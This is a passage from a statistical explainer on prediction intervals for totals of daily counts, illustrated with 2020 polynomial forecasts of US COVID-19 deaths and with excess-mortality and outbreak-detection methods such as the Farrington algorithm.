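The added interval does not generally have 95% coverage. If every daily count falls inside its own interval, the total must fall inside the added one. When the days are independent, this happens with probability 0.95^17, or 42%, so the coverage is at least 42%. The actual coverage is far higher because high and low days partly cancel. The total has a standard deviation of √17 σ, or 4.1σ, so the added interval extends about eight standard deviations either way and almost always contains the total. If instead the error is the same on all 17 days,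 the total has a standard deviation of 17σ and the coverage is exactly 95%.

The same 17 intervals therefore give very different coverage for the total, depending on a correlation that they do not show. Nixtla, which publishes forecasting software, notes in its documentation that an interval for each future step contains no information about how the steps relate to each other.

### Adding endpoints at a stricter level

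Kim and colleagues wanted an interval for the total with a guaranteed level of at least 95%. They made each daily interval wide enough for all 17 to hold at once with that probability:

1. Set the error rate for each day at α* = 1 − 0.95^(1/17), which is about 0.00301.
2. Build the single-day interval for each future day at the level 1 − α*, about 99.7%. With normal errors, this means using 2.97 in place of 1.96.
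3. Add the 17 lower limits, add the 17 upper limits, and add the known total to both sums.

The proof is short. Let Yⱼ be the count on day j, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be its limits. If aⱼ ≤ Yⱼ ≤ bⱼ on every day, adding the 17 inequalities gives Σaⱼ ≤ ΣYⱼ ≤ Σbⱼ. The total is inside its interval whenever all the days are inside theirs, and sometimes when they are not, so

Pr(Σaⱼ ≤ ΣYⱼ ≤ Σbⱼ) ≥ Pr(aⱼ ≤ Yⱼ ≤ bⱼ for all j) = (1 − α*)^17 = 0.95

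Only the first equals sign needs independent days.

One objection to that step is that all 17 intervals come from the same estimated coefficients, so if the fitted trend is too low, all of them are too low. The forecast errors are therefore not independent, even if the counts themselves are.

The bound still holds when the days share errors from the estimated coefficients. Suppose that, for a given set of estimates, each day's interval has probability p of containing the count. Good estimates make p higher than 99.7% and poor ones make it lower, but it averages 99.7% over all the data sets that could have arisen. For one set of estimates, the chance that all 17 intervals contain their counts is p^17, so the overall chance is the average of p^17. Since p^17 is a convex function of p, its average is at least the 17th power of the average p, which is 0.95. Shared errors make the misses cluster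 in a few bad forecasts, which raises the chance that a forecast has no misses. When p differs between days, an inequality that Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 gives the same bound for normal errors with any correlations.

A forecaster who does not want to assume normal errors can use the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the error rate by the number of days. The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so 17 intervals, each with an error rate of 0.05/17 = 0.00294, all hold with probability at least 95%, however the errors on different days are related. The multiplier rises only from 2.966 to 2.974. The R package by Liboschik and colleagues offers this adjustment for intervals that should all hold at once.

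Both versions need daily intervals that cover 99.7% of outcomes, and this coverage depends on the far tails of the distribution. If the counts are negative binomial with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 250, about 0.6% of days fall outside the normal formula's interval instead of 0.3%, nearly all of them above the upper limit. The guarantee for 17 days then falls from 95% to about 91%.

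In practice the method makes the interval too wide, because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. If the errors are jointly normal, adding the daily 95% limits already covers the total at least 95% of the time, whatever the correlations. Raising the daily level to 99.7% makes the interval about 50% wider than it needs to be even if the errors are perfectly correlated.

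The stricter level is useful against rare, large additions. Suppose the daily scatter has a standard deviation of 50, and each day also has a 2% chance of a bulk addition of 3,000 deaths. A 95% interval for one day can exclude the additions, since it may miss 2.5% of outcomes at the top. The upper limits for 17 days then leave room for only about 2,200 extra deaths in total, but the chance of at least one addition in that time is 1 − 0.98^17, or 29%. Daily intervals that truly covered 99.7% of outcomes would have to allow for the additions. The normal formula would not produce such intervals, because it accounts for the additions only through their effect on the variance.

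### Adding variances and covariances

The direct method is to work out the variance of the total. If day j has an error eⱼ with standard deviation σ, and errors k days apart have correlation ρₖ, then for L days

Var(e₁ + … + e_L) = σ² [L + 2 Σₖ (L − k) ρₖ], with k running from 1 to L − 1

The first term in the brackets comes from the L daily variances. The second comes from the covariances between days. There are L − k pairs of days k days apart, and each pair counts twice when the sum is squared.

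For 17 independent days, every ρₖ is zero and the variance is 17σ². If the correlation is instead 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day of separation, the pairs add 2 × (16 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.25 + 14 × 0.125 + …) = 2 × 15 = 30, which raises the variance to 47σ². If every correlation is 1, the variance is 17²σ² = 289σ². Multiplying each standard deviation by 1.96 gives the half-width, the distance from the forecast to either limit.

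| Errors on the 17 days | Variance of the total | Standard deviation | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17σ² | 4.1σ | 8.1σ |
| Correlation 0.5, halving each day | 47σ² | 6.9σ | 13.4σ |
| Perfectly correlated | 289σ² | 17σ | 33.3σ |
| Added endpoints (17 × 2.97σ), any correlation | | | 50.4σ |

Adding the endpoints of the daily intervals gives an interval for the total that is over six times as wide as necessary if the days are independent, and nearly four times as wide as necessary if they are moderately autocorrelated. Its advantage is that the forecaster does not have to know how strong the autocorrelation is.

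When the correlation between errors k days apart is ρ^k, the variance of a long total approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance for independent days. The ratio is 1.5 for ρ = 0.2, 3 for ρ = 0.5 and 9 for ρ = 0.8. Correlation that dies out within days multiplies the interval's width by a constant, and the total's standard deviation still grows with the square root of the number of days. This square-root growth does not hold for errors that never die out.

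### Errors that every day shares

As with a single day, the forecast error of a total combines random scatter with the error in the expected counts. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, derived the variance for a problem with the same structure. A firm must hold enough stock to last until the next delivery, L periods away, and it estimates the average demand per period from past sales. If the demands are independent with variance σ² and the estimated average is μ̂, the variance of the error in total demand is

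Lσ² + L² Var(μ̂)

The second term has L² because the same error in μ̂ enters every period. If μ̂ is too low by 10 units, the forecast total for 17 periods is too low by 170. The forecast errors are therefore correlated even though the demands are independent.

Prak and colleagues compare this with two common shortcuts. One uses Lσ² and leaves out the estimation error. The other multiplies the correct single-period error variance, σ² + Var(μ̂), by L, which counts the estimation error L times instead of L² times. In their calculations, such shortcuts led to safety stocks up to 30% too low. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* similarly criticises the second shortcut because, for many demand processes, it overlooks the autocorrelation of the forecast errors.

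If μ̂ is the average of n past days, its variance is σ²/n and the formula becomes Lσ²(1 + L/n). The RDocumentation page for the R function predIntPois gives the same expression for plain Poisson counts, with λ in place of σ². In the quasi-Poisson model, σ² is φλ. The error in μ̂ is shared by all L days, so its contribution to the total has a standard deviation of Lσ/√n, which grows in proportion to the horizon. The standard deviation from the random scatter of the future days grows with the square root of the horizon. The two are equal when L = n, so a forecast of the total for the next four weeks from a four-week average has as much error from the average as from the scatter of the future days.

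A trend has a growth rate as well as a level, and an error in the growth rate makes each day's forecast worse than the one before. For a regression with a log link, the variance of the error in the expected total is approximately

g C gᵀ, where g = Σⱼ λ̂ⱼxⱼ

C and the rows xⱼ are the same as in the single-day formula. This one calculation accounts for all the covariances between the days' estimates. The prediction variance also includes the variance of the future scatter, Σφλ̂ⱼ or Σ(λ̂ⱼ + κλ̂ⱼ²).

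The table shows this for a straight-line trend on the log scale, fitted to 28 days with 1,500 deaths a day and φ = 65. The fitted trend happens to be flat, and the days are independent.

| Days in the total | SD from daily scatter | SD from error in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312 | 121 |
| 7 | 826 | 986 |
| 17 | 1,287 | 2,969 |
| 34 | 1,821 | 7,957 |

For tomorrow's count, the scatter is more than twice as large as the error in the trend. For a weekly total, the trend error is larger than the scatter, and for a 17-day total it is more than twice as large. Going from 17 to 34 days multiplies the scatter by 1.4 and the trend error by 2.7, while an error in the level alone would double.

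With 25,500 deaths expected over the 17 days, the 95% interval for the total depends heavily on how the forecaster combines these errors:

| Method | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Daily scatter only | 2,520 |
| Adding the daily variances, ignoring covariances | 2,910 |
| Adding variances and covariances | 6,340 |
| Added endpoints | 18,100 |

The second method is an easy mistake to make because it starts from correct single-day intervals, but it combines them as if their errors were independent. Its interval would contain only about 63% of totals. Adding the endpoints gives an interval almost three times as wide as the correct one, from 7,400 to 43,600 deaths. Its coverage guarantee holds, but it would be of little use to a hospital.

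Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used the covariance method for totals of weekly, monthly or quarterly deaths. They fitted a linear regression to each country's deaths from 2015 to 2019 and forecast the deaths for 2020. Their variance for the total is

wᵀSw + σ² Σₜ wₜ

where S is the covariance matrix of the forecasts and wₜ is the number of times that week t enters the total. They used the same forecast for a given week of 2021 as for that week of 2020, so a week in both years has wₜ = 2. An error in its forecast counts twice and contributes four times the variance, whereas the random scatter of two separate weeks only doubles. Karlinsky and Kobak point out that they assumed independent noise, and that real noise may be autocorrelated.

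### Estimating autocorrelation from the residuals

To estimate the correlation between days, the forecaster needs residuals on a common scale. Liboschik and colleagues recommend looking at the autocorrelation of the Pearson residuals, which divide each deviation by the standard deviation that the model assigns to that day:

rₜ = (yₜ − λ̂ₜ) / √V̂ₜ

where V̂ₜ is φ̂λ̂ₜ in the quasi-Poisson model and λ̂ₜ + κ̂λ̂ₜ² in the negative binomial model. The estimated autocorrelation at a lag of k days is

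ρ̂ₖ = Σₜ rₜ rₜ₊ₖ / Σₜ rₜ²

where the upper sum covers all pairs of days k apart. In the quasi-Poisson model φ̂ cancels, so the plain Poisson residuals give the same answer.

In the invented week used earlier to estimate φ, the products of neighbouring days' Poisson residuals are −3.6, 0.6, 0.7, −5.6, 2.7 and −1.1. Dividing their sum, −6.3, by the sum of the squared residuals, 20.85, gives an estimated lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.30. If the days are independent, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96/√n of zero, where n is the number of days. For seven days this limit is 0.74, so an estimate of −0.30 is no evidence of correlation. For the 76 days of the US series it is 0.22, low enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 but not one of 0.1.

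For the variance formula, it is better to take ρ from the estimated autocorrelation at lag 1, check that the estimate at lag 2 is near ρ², and use ρ^k for the other lags. Using the estimates for all lags does not work because, if the residuals add up to zero, those estimates add up to exactly −1/2, however strongly the days are related. Positive estimates at short lags are then offset by negative ones at long lags, most of which are noise. A high estimate at lag 7 points to a weekday pattern that the model has missed.

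Two things push the estimated autocorrelations for the US series towards zero. The residual for April 16 accounts for roughly half of the sum of squares in the denominator, but its products with neighbouring residuals may not increase the numerator in proportion. Without that day, the estimates could be about twice as large. The flexible trend also follows runs of high or low days, which lowers both these estimates and the estimate of φ.

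Kim and colleagues tested independence differently. They divided the 76 days into six blocks of 12 or 13 days, counted the positive and negative residuals in each, and found no significant difference between the blocks (χ² = 4.47 with 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.48). This is weak evidence that the days are independent, because the test does not compare neighbouring days and so could detect only runs of same-sign residuals long enough to fill much of a block. Even those were unlikely to be detected, because a fifth-degree trend has six coefficients, counting the intercept, and can come close to balancing the residuals within each of six blocks.

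Autocorrelation also makes the fitted trend less certain than the usual standard errors suggest. In the example with 1,500 deaths a day, a correlation that starts at 0.5 and halves each day raises the correct half-width from 6,340 to about 10,000. Most of the increase comes from the added uncertainty in the trend, so a forecaster who included autocorrelation only in the future scatter would miss most of it.

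### Simulating whole paths

Simulation combines all these errors without a separate formula for each. The procedure is the same as for a single day, except that each draw of coefficients supplies the expected counts for all 17 days, and the forecaster adds the 17 simulated counts to the known total before taking the quantiles.

Each path uses the same coefficients for every day, so a path whose growth rate is too high stays too high. A program that draws new coefficients for every day gives correct single-day intervals, but errors in the trend cancel within each path, and the half-width for the total in the example would be near 2,910 instead of 6,340. Adding up daily quantiles from saved simulations also gives the wrong interval for the total, because the quantiles don't record which counts belonged to the same path.

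OTexts uses this method to forecast total Australian gas production over six months. The average of 10,000 simulated totals was 281.7, and adding the monthly forecasts gave 281.8, so simulation barely changed the point forecast. The 95% interval ran from 254.1 to 311.4, extending slightly further above the forecast than below it.

If the residuals are autocorrelated, the simulated counts should be too. One way is to simulate a normal series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus independent noise, convert each value to the gamma multiplier at the same quantile, and draw a Poisson count whose mean is the expected count times that multiplier. The series should start from the latest residual. If the last day was 300 deaths above the trend and ρ is 0.5, we would expect the next few days to be 150, 75 and 38 above it, and the total to be about 300 higher than the trend alone implies.

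A model that predicts each day's deaths from past counts already includes the dependence between days. Liboschik and colleagues simulate paths from such models to forecast more than one day ahead, but warn that their intervals leave out the error in estimating the coefficients. This error can account for most of the uncertainty in a total. Their package can also simulate new series from the fitted model and re-estimate the coefficients on each, which it does to compute standard errors. To include the estimation error in the interval, a forecaster could simulate each future path with a different one of these sets of coefficients.

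### Why the total has a floor

The number of people who have died cannot fall, so the lower limit for a future total should never be below the total already recorded. Simulated paths always meet this condition because every simulated count is zero or more. The added-endpoints method meets it if the forecaster replaces negative daily limits with zero, as Kim and colleagues do.

The normal formula can put the lower limit for a cumulative total below the current total, even though cumulative deaths cannot fall. If a forecaster expects 11,000 more deaths with a standard deviation of 7,000, the lower limit of the 95% interval is 2,720 deaths below the current total. Raising it to the current total does not reduce the coverage, because the part removed contains no possible outcomes. The upper limit is probably too low in such cases, as with a single day.

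When the daily limits are cut off at zero, adding them gives a lopsided interval for the total. In the forecast for June 1, the 17 lower limits added only 251 deaths to the recorded total, while the upper limit for the total was 21,447 above the point forecast. In the forecast made on July 2 with both bulk additions left in place, every daily lower limit was zero, so the lower limit for the July 16 total was 128,062, the number already recorded. The interval therefore allowed for two weeks without a reported death, although the point forecast was for about 15,000 more.

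The published total can fall, even though cumulative deaths cannot, because agencies sometimes remove deaths that they counted twice or assigned to the wrong cause. A large removal can outweigh several days of new deaths. An interval that starts from the recorded total does not account for these corrections.

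## The forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and what happened

Kim and colleagues fitted a fifth-degree trend with weekday effects to US deaths through May 15, 2020, and forecast 96,876 deaths by June 1. They added up the limits of 17 daily intervals to get an interval of 86,157 to 118,323 for that total. The recorded total was 104,383, which was within the interval, and the point forecast was 7% too low.

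### The forecast for June 1 as new deaths

The 7% error in total deaths makes the forecast look better than it was, because that total includes the 85,906 deaths the country had already recorded when the forecast began. The model predicted 10,970 deaths after May 15, or 645 a day. The country recorded 18,477, or 1,087 a day, which is 68% more than predicted.

The interval ran from 251 to 32,417 new deaths, or from about 15 to about 1,900 a day. Reported deaths had averaged about 1,460 a day in the week to May 15. The interval therefore included both deaths nearly stopping and a daily average nearly a third higher than that week's.

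The lower limit would have been of little use to a hospital planner. It implied an average of 15 deaths a day over the next two weeks, which was not a serious possibility because many of the people who would die in that time were already ill on May 15. The upper limit was more useful, as a worst case to prepare for. The interval extended far on both sides of 100,000, so it did not help answer the public's question of whether deaths would pass that number.

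Some of the interval's width comes from adding the daily limits. Each upper limit is 2.97 standard deviations above its day's forecast. The 17 upper limits add up to 21,447 more than the point forecast, so the daily standard deviations add up to about 7,230. The standard deviation of the total cannot exceed this sum, so with normal errors a 95% interval did not need to extend above about 111,000 and would still have contained the outcome. An interval that treated the 17 errors as independent would have ended near 101,000, too low to contain the outcome.

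Kim and colleagues also made this forecast in hindsight. Their model used only data through May 15, but their paper uses data through July 2, so they knew the outcome when they wrote it. That knowledge may have influenced choices such as the degree of the trend or the starting date.

### Seventeen forecasts of the same total

Kim and colleagues then repeated the forecast of the June 1 total, adding one day of data each time, through May 31. The table shows eight of the 17 forecasts.

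| Data through | Point forecast | Interval | Shortfall of the point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 15 | 96,876 | 86,157 to 118,323 | 7,507 |
| May 19 | 96,482 | 90,639 to 104,727 | 7,901 |
| May 23 | 101,010 | 96,567 to 106,057 | 3,373 |
| May 24 | 101,903 | 97,632 to 106,545 | 2,480 |
| May 26 | 101,221 | 98,651 to 103,863 | 3,162 |
| May 27 | 100,975 | 99,299 to 102,651 | 3,408 |
| May 28 | 102,661 | 100,515 to 105,037 | 1,722 |
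| May 31 | 104,344 | 104,022 to 104,665 | 39 |

All 17 point forecasts were too low. Fifteen of the prediction intervals contained the outcome, and the two that didn't were for the forecasts based on data through May 26 and May 27.

Memorial Day probably caused those misses. The holiday fell on Monday, May 25, but the ECDC dates run a day late, so its reports appear under Tuesday, May 26, which the model treats as an ordinary working day. A fifth-degree curve bends down to fit a low count on that date, as if deaths were falling. Kim and colleagues note that daily deaths were elevated from May 28, which is consistent with a backlog from the holiday.

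The interval from May 27 was also too narrow because the gamma-multiplier model predicts less scatter when the expected count is lower. With ξ = 16.89, the daily standard deviation is about 245 at 1,000 expected deaths and about 100 at 400. The interval is therefore narrowest when the trend is furthest below the true level of deaths.

Fifteen of the 17 intervals (88%) contained the total, but this percentage is not an estimate of the method's coverage. The forecasts share one outcome and most of their data, so they are closer to one test than to 17. For example, if a state had added 600 deaths from earlier days to its count on the last day, about a third as many as New Jersey added in June, only 11 of the intervals would have contained the total. The forecasts would have been the same, because none of them used that day's count.

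The later forecasts were also easier because there were fewer deaths left to predict, but the error did not shrink steadily. The May 19 forecast was worse than the May 15 forecast, and the May 27 forecast was worse than the May 23 forecast.

### Forecasts that broke down

Kim and colleagues conclude from this exercise that the fifth-degree model appears stable. They also report that it broke down when the data ended on or before May 10, only five days before the first forecast in the series, so the stability they found applies only to the second half of May.

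They attribute the trouble to sharp rises and falls in the daily counts. The count was 1,369 on April 28, then 2,110 and 2,611 on the next two days, and these two high counts made the forecast for June 1 jump. From May 3 to May 11 the counts were 1,317, 1,297, 1,252, 2,144, 2,353, 2,239, 1,510, 1,624 and 734, and the forecasts swung widely. Much of this movement is the usual weekly pattern, which the weekday terms should account for. The trend is too flexible to extrapolate, because a few such counts can change it sharply.

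A forecaster using the same method on May 8 would have had no warning from later data, but could have gotten one by dropping the last day of data, refitting the model, forecasting the same date again, and repeating this for each of the last seven or ten days. If the forecasts change by more than their intervals allow, the model isn't ready to use.

### The forecast for July 16

Kim and colleagues next used data through July 2, when the total was 128,062 deaths, to forecast the total for July 16. They published the paper before the outcome was known. They fitted the model twice, once with the two bulk additions left on the days they were reported and once with them spread over earlier days.

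| | Additions left in place | Additions spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast total | 143,272 | 146,055 |
| Interval | 128,062 to 176,957 | 128,121 to 185,369 |
| New deaths forecast | 15,210 | 17,993 |
| New deaths a day, forecast | 1,086 | 1,285 |
| New deaths a day, interval | 0 to 3,493 | 4 to 4,093 |

The recorded total on July 16 was about 137,400, an increase of about 9,400 deaths, or 670 a day. Both intervals contained that total, but both point forecasts were too high, the first by 62% of that increase and the second by more than 90%.

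These intervals are even weaker evidence for the model than the one for June 1, because they were wide enough to contain almost any outcome. The first lower limit is the total on July 2, so it was almost certain to be correct. Reaching the upper limits would have taken an average of about 3,500 or 4,100 deaths a day for 14 days, when the average for the previous month had been about 760.

Spreading out the additions removed two outliers, which, as expected, narrowed the intervals for the days already observed. But it widened the interval for July 16, because the curve fitted to the adjusted data rises faster after July 2, and higher expected counts bring more scatter and larger errors in the trend. Cleaning the data is still right, but it can't correct a trend that extrapolates badly.

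### Carrying last week's average forward

A complex forecast is worth using only if it does better than a simple one. The simplest baseline assumes that daily deaths will stay at their average over the last seven days, which a forecaster can calculate by hand.

Reported deaths totaled about 10,200 in the week to May 15, or 1,460 a day. Another 17 days at that rate gives about 24,900 new deaths and a total of about 110,800. For the July forecast, reported deaths averaged about 600 a day in the week to July 2, excluding 1,854 earlier deaths from New Jersey. Another 14 days at that rate gives about 8,500 new deaths and a total of about 136,500.

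| Period | New deaths recorded | Fifth-degree model | Last week's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 to June 1 | 18,477 | 10,970 | about 24,900 |
| July 3 to July 16 | about 9,400 | 15,210 | about 8,500 |

The baseline was closer both times. In May it was only slightly closer, with an error of about 6,400 against 7,507. It was too high, while the other forecast was too low. The baseline would still have been closer with any weekly average between 645 and 1,528 deaths a day. Part of its error arose because the 17 days included three Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays but only two of every other day. Repeating the last week's count for each weekday, instead of using the weekly average, lowers the forecast by about 500 deaths.

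In July the baseline missed by about 900 deaths and the polynomial by about 5,900. The baseline would still have been closer under either of two other treatments of the data. Including New Jersey's addition would have made its forecast about 2,800 too high. Using the average since June 1 without the addition, 704 deaths a day, would have made it about 500 too high.

Two forecasts are too few to show that a flat line is generally better, and it does poorly when deaths are changing fast. With φ = 65 and the formula for a total based on an average of past days, the May baseline has a 95% interval of about 106,200 to 115,400, which misses the outcome because the formula doesn't account for a falling trend. The July interval, about 134,000 to 139,000, contains the outcome and is about a tenth as wide as the polynomial's. Still, the fifth-degree trend added error both times, although it was fitted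 to 76 days of data in May and 124 in July.

### Why the curve missed in both directions

In May the fitted curve fell too fast. A fall from 1,460 deaths a day in mid-May to the forecast average of 645 implies a decline of about 7% a day, which halves deaths every ten days. Recorded deaths fell by about 2.5% a day, which halves them every four weeks. In July the curve rose too fast. The forecast implies growth of 5% to 6% a day, while recorded deaths grew by about 1%.

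Errors in opposite directions are typical of a flexible polynomial, because the last stretch of data determines which way the curve heads. The size of the problem is easy to work out for this series. Suppose the trend is a polynomial of degree p on the log scale, fitted to n days with the same percentage scatter each day. If u is the day number rescaled so that the data run from −1 to 1, the squared standard error of the log of the expected count is about

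s² = (1/ξn) Σₖ (2k + 1) Pₖ(u)², with k running from 0 to p

where Pₖ is the Legendre polynomial of degree k, one of a standard family of curves that stay between −1 and 1 inside the data and grow quickly outside it. For June 1, u is about 1.43. The first polynomial is 1.43 there, the third is 5.2 and the fifth is about 25.

With n = 76 and ξ = 16.89, one standard error in the expected count on June 1 is about 8% for a straight-line trend, a factor of 1.5 for a third-degree trend, and a factor of about 12 for a fifth-degree trend. The fifth power alone accounts for more than four-fifths of s² at degree 5. The April 16 count inflates the estimated scatter, but even if the true scatter is 17%, the factor for a fifth-degree trend is still nearly 6.

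As with the interval for a single day, an error this large makes the normal formula unreliable, because its symmetric limits cut off much of the long upper tail. The upper limit for June 1 was high enough, but the formula cannot be relied on to make it so.

Degrees 3 and 5 were practically tied on quasi-AIC over the observed days. How they extrapolate is a better basis for choosing between them, and it favours degree 3.

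### What changes in behaviour can explain

Kim and colleagues also point to the reopening of the economy, the nationwide protests after the killing of George Floyd, shifting hotspots and revisions to the counts. They left these out of the model to rely only on the data.

These events matter more for the summer than for the forecast of June 1. Deaths lagged cases by two weeks, and cases were recorded several days after infection, so most people who died in the second half of May had caught the virus in April or the first days of May, when few states had been open for long. A curve that fell too steeply explains the shortfall in the May forecast better than reopening does. If reopening had caused it, deaths should have stopped falling, but they kept falling after June 1 and averaged about 700 a day through July 2.

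Infections later rose again. Ali Mokdad, one of the creators of the IHME model, told CNN that greater mobility and an early relaxation of social distancing had led to the increase. This was one reason the model's projection for October 1 was raised from about 170,000 deaths to about 201,000. By September 4, more than 187,000 people had died, according to Johns Hopkins University figures reported by the Miami Herald, so deaths had averaged about 1,000 a day since July 16.

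Kim and colleagues had noticed that their fitted curve began to rise after July 2, and called this ominous. Deaths did rise, and eventually came close to the rate the model had forecast for early July. This was not much of a success for the method, because the curve was fitted only to past deaths, without data on infections, mobility or policy, and it predicted the rise several weeks too early. Including recent cases would at least have provided a basis for forecasting a rise.

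### A forecast one month ahead

Kim and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Open Statistics* in 2021. It forecasts the total for October 1 from data through September 1, and compares the daily and cumulative counts with the limits of the intervals through September 25, six days before the target date. As with the 17 forecasts in May, even a complete month would be a single test of the total, because an error in the trend affects every day after September 1.

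The US total on October 1 was about 207,000 deaths, which is consistent with press reports from before and after that date. ABC News (2020) reported a Johns Hopkins count of 213,000 on October 9, and the total had grown by about 740 a day since September 4.

A 30-day horizon is about twice as long as the one Kim and colleagues chose for their July forecast, but the longer series partly makes up for this. The June 1 forecast went 17 days beyond 76 days of data, while the October 1 forecast went 30 days beyond 185 days, a shorter distance relative to the series. By the formula above, a fifth-degree trend with the same scatter would leave the expected count on October 1 uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 12.

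But the formula assumes that a fifth-degree curve is the right shape. Over six months the curve has to fit a steep rise in spring, a slow fall, a second rise in summer and the start of another fall, which uses most of its flexibility. A longer series reduces the error in the coefficients, but it also makes it more likely that no single fifth-degree polynomial fits.

### The limits that Kim and colleagues list

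Kim and colleagues name four limitations of their approach. The first is that the model sets no upper bound on total deaths. Compartmental models, which track how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered, do have one because they run out of susceptible people. This limitation made no practical difference in 2020, since 100,000 deaths in a country of 330 million is far below any such bound.

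The second is that high powers of time make the forecasts very sensitive to outliers such as the bulk additions. They suggest using methods that resist outliers, or penalising the curve for rising or falling too fast. A penalty would address the cause of both misses, because each time the curve changed too quickly beyond the data. They add that intervals from such a method would need new theory. Until that exists, a forecaster can get intervals by simulation, repeating the penalised fit on each simulated series.

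Because of these two limits, they judged the method unsuitable for long horizons and forecast only about two weeks ahead in July. The results suggest that even two weeks was too far ahead, because the point forecasts were worse than a flat line and the intervals were too wide to guide a decision.

Third, they fixed the form of the trend in advance instead of choosing it anew for each data set. They warn that a forecaster who chooses the model from the data must include the uncertainty of that choice in the interval. Their own interval leaves out this uncertainty, although they compared nine degrees before choosing the fifth.

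The fourth limit is the use of plain powers of the day number. They suggest replacing these with Legendre polynomials, trigonometric functions, splines or wavelets. Legendre polynomials up to the fifth degree describe exactly the same curves as the first five powers of time, so switching to them would make the calculation more stable but leave every forecast unchanged. Trigonometric functions would make the forecast epidemic repeat itself. Of these options, only a natural spline would directly limit how sharply the forecast can turn after the last day of data, because it continues as a straight line on the log scale.

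## Forecasting expected deaths to measure excess deaths

Deaths from all causes are much easier to forecast than deaths from a new epidemic, because a national registry usually holds years of weekly counts, deaths rise every winter and fall every summer, and the yearly total changes slowly. Overdispersed Poisson regression can therefore estimate the expected deaths for 2020, which are the deaths that would have occurred without the pandemic. Excess deaths are the recorded deaths minus the expected deaths.

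Epidemiologists use excess deaths because the figure does not depend on how many people a country tested or what doctors wrote on death certificates. It includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent deaths from flu or traffic accidents. However, the data usually take about four weeks to arrive, even in developed countries, according to *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* (Ferenci, 2023).

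### Why deaths from all causes suit the method

*Introduction to excessmort* (Irizarry and Acosta, 2025) fitted a quasi-Poisson regression to weekly deaths in Massachusetts from 2017 to 2019. The dispersion factor was 1.36, compared with about 65 for the US COVID-19 series. The expected number of deaths in a typical January week was 1,265, with a standard error of 0.008 on the log scale. With these values, the 95% prediction interval for one week's deaths extends 84 deaths, or about 7%, on either side, compared with 49% for 1,000 COVID-19 deaths a day.

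The dispersion factor is this low partly because Irizarry and Acosta left out a month of the severe 2017–18 flu season. Flu deaths vary a lot from winter to winter, and Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, found that 95% intervals for expected deaths covered only 85% of winter weeks.

Expected deaths are easier to forecast mainly because their trend is simple. A straight line on the log scale, plus a seasonal pattern that repeats every year, describes most countries' deaths well, so the forecaster does not need a fifth-degree curve. Relative to the length of the data, a forecast of 2020 from five years of history still reaches about as far ahead as the forecast of June 1 from 76 days.

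### The Farrington algorithm

In 1996 Paddy Farrington and colleagues published an algorithm for the UK's Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre, which needed to scan reports of many infections every week for signs of an outbreak. It had to work on rare and common diseases without anyone adjusting it for each one. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, call it the method of choice at European public health institutes. The steps, for a forecast of week 20 of 2020, are:

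1. Take the same week and the three weeks on either side of it in each of the last five years. These are weeks 17 to 23 of 2015 to 2019, or 35 counts. Using only these weeks accounts for the season without a seasonal term.
2. Fit a quasi-Poisson regression with log λₜ = α + βt, and set φ to 1 if the estimate is lower.
3. Reduce the weight of weeks with unusually high counts, which may be past outbreaks. The algorithm calculates an Anscombe residual for each week, which is a deviation rescaled to follow roughly a standard normal distribution. If the residual is above 1, the algorithm divides the week's weight by the square of the residual, so a residual of 3 cuts the weight to a ninth.
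4. Fit the regression again with these weights, and estimate φ again.
5. Drop the trend if it is not statistically significant, if there are too few years of data, or if it would extrapolate too far.
6. Calculate the expected count and an upper limit for week 20, and raise an alarm if the actual count is above the limit.

The settings in step 1 are common, but they can be changed. *Changes in Health Care Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Japan, also used three weeks on either side and five years.

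The upper limit allows for the long upper tail of small counts. Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues explain in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* (2023) that a Poisson count raised to the power 2/3 has a nearly symmetric distribution. The algorithm therefore adds the margin for error on that scale and then converts back.

Let τ = φ̂ + Var(λ̂)/λ̂, so that τλ̂ is the prediction variance for a single count, as before. A small change in the count changes its 2/3 power by (2/3)λ^(−1/3) times as much. The standard deviation of the 2/3 power is therefore about (2/3)λ^(−1/3)√(τλ), which equals λ^(2/3) · (2/3)√(τ/λ). Adding z of these standard deviations to λ^(2/3) and raising the result to the power 3/2 gives

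U = λ̂ [1 + (2/3) z √(τ/λ̂)]^(3/2)

With 10 expected cases, τ = 2 and z = 2.58, the upper limit is 23.5 with the transformation and 21.5 with the normal formula. For 1,265 expected deaths a week in Massachusetts, the two limits differ by less than 2 deaths. So the transformation matters for rare diseases but makes almost no difference for a state's total deaths.

According to *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the algorithm ranks its alarms by a score, which is the count's distance above the expected count divided by the limit's distance above the expected count. A score of 1 or more is an alarm because the count has reached the limit.

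### The revision by Noufaily and colleagues

Angela Noufaily and colleagues published a revised version in 2013 that raised fewer false alarms. In step 3, the original algorithm reduced the weight of weeks with a residual above 1. About 16% of ordinary weeks exceed this cut-off, all with higher counts than expected. Reducing their weight lowered φ̂ and therefore the upper limit, which caused some of the false alarms. The revision uses a cut-off of 2.58, which only about 0.5% of ordinary weeks exceed.

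The revised version also uses every week of the past five years except the most recent 26, which it leaves out so that an outbreak already under way does not raise the expected count. It handles the season by dividing the year into ten periods, each with its own coefficient:

log λₜ = θ + βt + δⱼ₍ₜ₎

where j(t) is the period that contains week t. One period consists of the seven weeks around the current date, and the other nine have about five weeks each. The regression then has about 235 counts and 11 coefficients instead of 35 counts and 2 coefficients. By the formula given earlier, the relative standard error of φ̂ falls from about 25% to 9%. The trend stays in the model even when it is not significant, unless the data are very sparse.

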